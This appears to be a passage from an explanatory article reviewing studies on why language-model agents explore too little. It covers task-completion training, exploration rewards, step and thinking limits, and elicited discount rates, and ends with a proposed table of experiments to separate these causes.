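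The models in the chemistry experiments had no such trouble acting on what they wrote. They are newer and larger, but the tasks also differ. It is obvious which of ten buttons are untried, so a model that doesn't press them doesn't lack information. The hard part of the chemistry task is finding the informative reactions among thousands of possible ones.

When the researchers started the largest model off with one try of each button, it did almost as well as the UCB algorithm. Giving it those tries is like paying a Bangladeshi family's bus fare for a first season in the city. The model used the results well, so its main weakness was in gathering information.

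Training helped the smallest model too. Reinforcement learning on the buttons' rewards increased the share of buttons it tried by 12%, after an initial fall. When the researchers added a training bonus for pressing untried buttons, the share rose from 50% to 70%. A model trained to copy the UCB algorithm's choices did about as well as the algorithm.

These results show that changing the training incentive can change how much a model explores, but not that a bad incentive caused the original behavior. A bonus for exploring also gives the model practice at it, so the improvement could come from the new incentive or from greater skill.

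### Training that rewards finishing the task

Training that makes agents explore less provides better evidence that incentives can cause the problem. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models into three simulated worlds (household chores, science experiments and crafting) and told them only to learn as much as possible within 100 steps. The researchers had listed the places, objects and possible actions worth discovering, and measured the share each model found. They then gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the notes changed its success at real tasks.

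| Explorer | Average steps used, out of 100 | Share discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to complete tasks | 9 | 13% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 29% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to complete tasks | 31 | 19% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 62 | 31% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 90% | +8.6 |

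Both Qwen models discovered less after reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. One possible explanation is that such training teaches an agent to do what the current task requires and then stop, because it does not reward finding information that would help only with a later task. The agent may therefore have learned a short horizon that nobody intended and that users cannot see in any setting.

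Rewarding discovery directly had the opposite effect. Ye and colleagues trained models on five ordinary task runs for every run that rewarded exploration. Across the three worlds, Qwen3-4B's average success rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with both kinds of run, and to 79.5% if it could also explore before starting the task. In tasks the agents failed, the share of actions that repeated earlier ones fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20%. As with the bonus for new buttons, the agents may have become more motivated to explore, better at it, or both.

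Skill also matters. GPT-4.1 discovered much more than LLaMA3.1-8B in far fewer steps. Qwen3-4B did worse with its own notes than with none, but much better with notes from Claude Opus 4.5, so there was useful information that Qwen3-4B couldn't find for itself. An agent that explores this badly is right to explore little, much as a pupil at a bad school may be right to leave.

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in text-based games and then tested what the agents knew about each game's world. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. An agent can evidently succeed without learning much about its surroundings, so a reward for completing tasks is a poor incentive to learn.

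GPT-5.1 did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent could discover only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to explore. But if an agent had never tried the box, the correct answer was that it couldn't know, so some of the errors may come from guessing. Special memory systems did not consistently raise the scores, so a shortage of memory is an unlikely explanation.

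### More steps and more thinking

A limit on steps doesn't explain the results in the three simulated worlds. After being trained to complete tasks, Qwen2.5-7B left about 90 of its 100 steps unused. LLaMA3.1-8B used nearly all of its steps in the science world but discovered only 34% of what was there, while Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89% in the same number of steps.

Ye and colleagues also varied the number of exploration steps in the household world. However many steps the agents had, the one trained to explore discovered more than the one trained only on tasks, and its notes helped Qwen3-4B more. But with only ten steps, both agents' notes made Qwen3-4B perform worse on balance. Exploration can therefore be like a school course that helps only if completed, and an agent with just ten steps to spare may do better to start the task without exploring.

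These comparisons probably understate the resources exploration takes, because an agent that explored first got those steps in addition to the ones it used for the task. Someone who pays for each step would need to know whether exploring still helps when exploration and the task share a fixed number of steps.

Limits on thinking also affect performance, at least for small models. Schmied and colleagues varied how much text the smallest Gemma model could write before each choice during training. Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) made the model perform as well as the trained 9-billion-parameter model, and a lower limit made it perform worse. But in the chemistry experiments, models that reasoned before choosing stayed even closer to their past experiments than models that didn't, so more thinking doesn't stop an agent from relying too heavily on what is already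 in the prompt.

### Choices between dated sums of money

If language models were simply impatient, it should show when they choose between money now and more money later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and coauthors suggested that models may discount hyperbolically, which means that the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. Fish and colleagues asked 16 models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum after one of four delays, and worked out the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. Four of the models also took part in the comparison of exploration among reasoning models:

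| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro is the only one of the 16 models whose discount rate falls with each longer delay, as hyperbolic discounting requires. The rate is lower at one year than at one month for 14 models, but higher again at five years for 12. Most models answered consistently at each delay, so random answers are unlikely to explain this pattern. Rewording the question in 36 ways made little difference to the overall rate.

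Interest over one month is so small that rounding could produce part of the pattern. At a yearly rate of 12%, $100 now is equivalent to $101 in a month. Four models have one-month rates between 12.1% and 12.7%, which may reflect answers of one extra dollar. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 24.8% corresponds to about two extra dollars.

An agent's discount curve, whether hyperbolic or irregular, doesn't show why the agent explores too little. People who can't foresee the future clearly, or who doubt they will be paid, can produce a hyperbolic curve without preferring the present. A language model doesn't receive or need the money, and its answers may reflect text about interest rates in its training data.

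The rates are also far too low to matter. If each step takes a minute, even a rate of 24.8% a year gives a γ of about 0.9999995 per step, far above the 0.556 at which exploring became worthwhile in the earlier example.

The results for the four models in the table are also the reverse of what we would expect if impatience about money caused poor exploration. The model o4-mini was the most patient at every delay but explored the least. Gemini 3 Pro was the least patient and explored more than o4-mini. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern.

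### Tests that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied the agent's information, training horizon, number of steps and cost of failure in the same task. If only one cause were at work, the results should look like this:

| Change | Training taught it to ignore later payoffs | It can't tell what is worth trying | It has too few steps | Failed attempts cost too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
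| Train it on several tasks in the same world and count the reward from all of them | **explores more** | little change, unless practice builds the skill | no change | no change |
| Estimate how much each option would teach it | no change | **explores better** | no change | no change |
| Allow more steps | no change | explores more, but badly | **explores more** | may explore more, if it has time to recover |
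| Let it undo a failed attempt | no change | no change | no change, if undoing takes a step | **explores more** |

The change in training would be the most informative of these, because the evidence that training shortens an agent's horizon is indirect. Ye and colleagues rewarded discovery itself, which can make an agent explore even if it gives no weight to later rewards. In the proposed test, the agent would get no extra reward for discovery, so it would explore more during its first task only if it had learned that the information would increase its reward in later ones.

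Risk has had the least attention. GPT-5.4 mentioned CgMe-PPh, the ligand it avoided, in only 23% of rounds. When it did, it described the ligand as "unknown, high risk" but often also as promising to explore, and usually still chose something else. The researchers could have tested whether the risk affected its choices by promising not to count a failed experiment against the budget.
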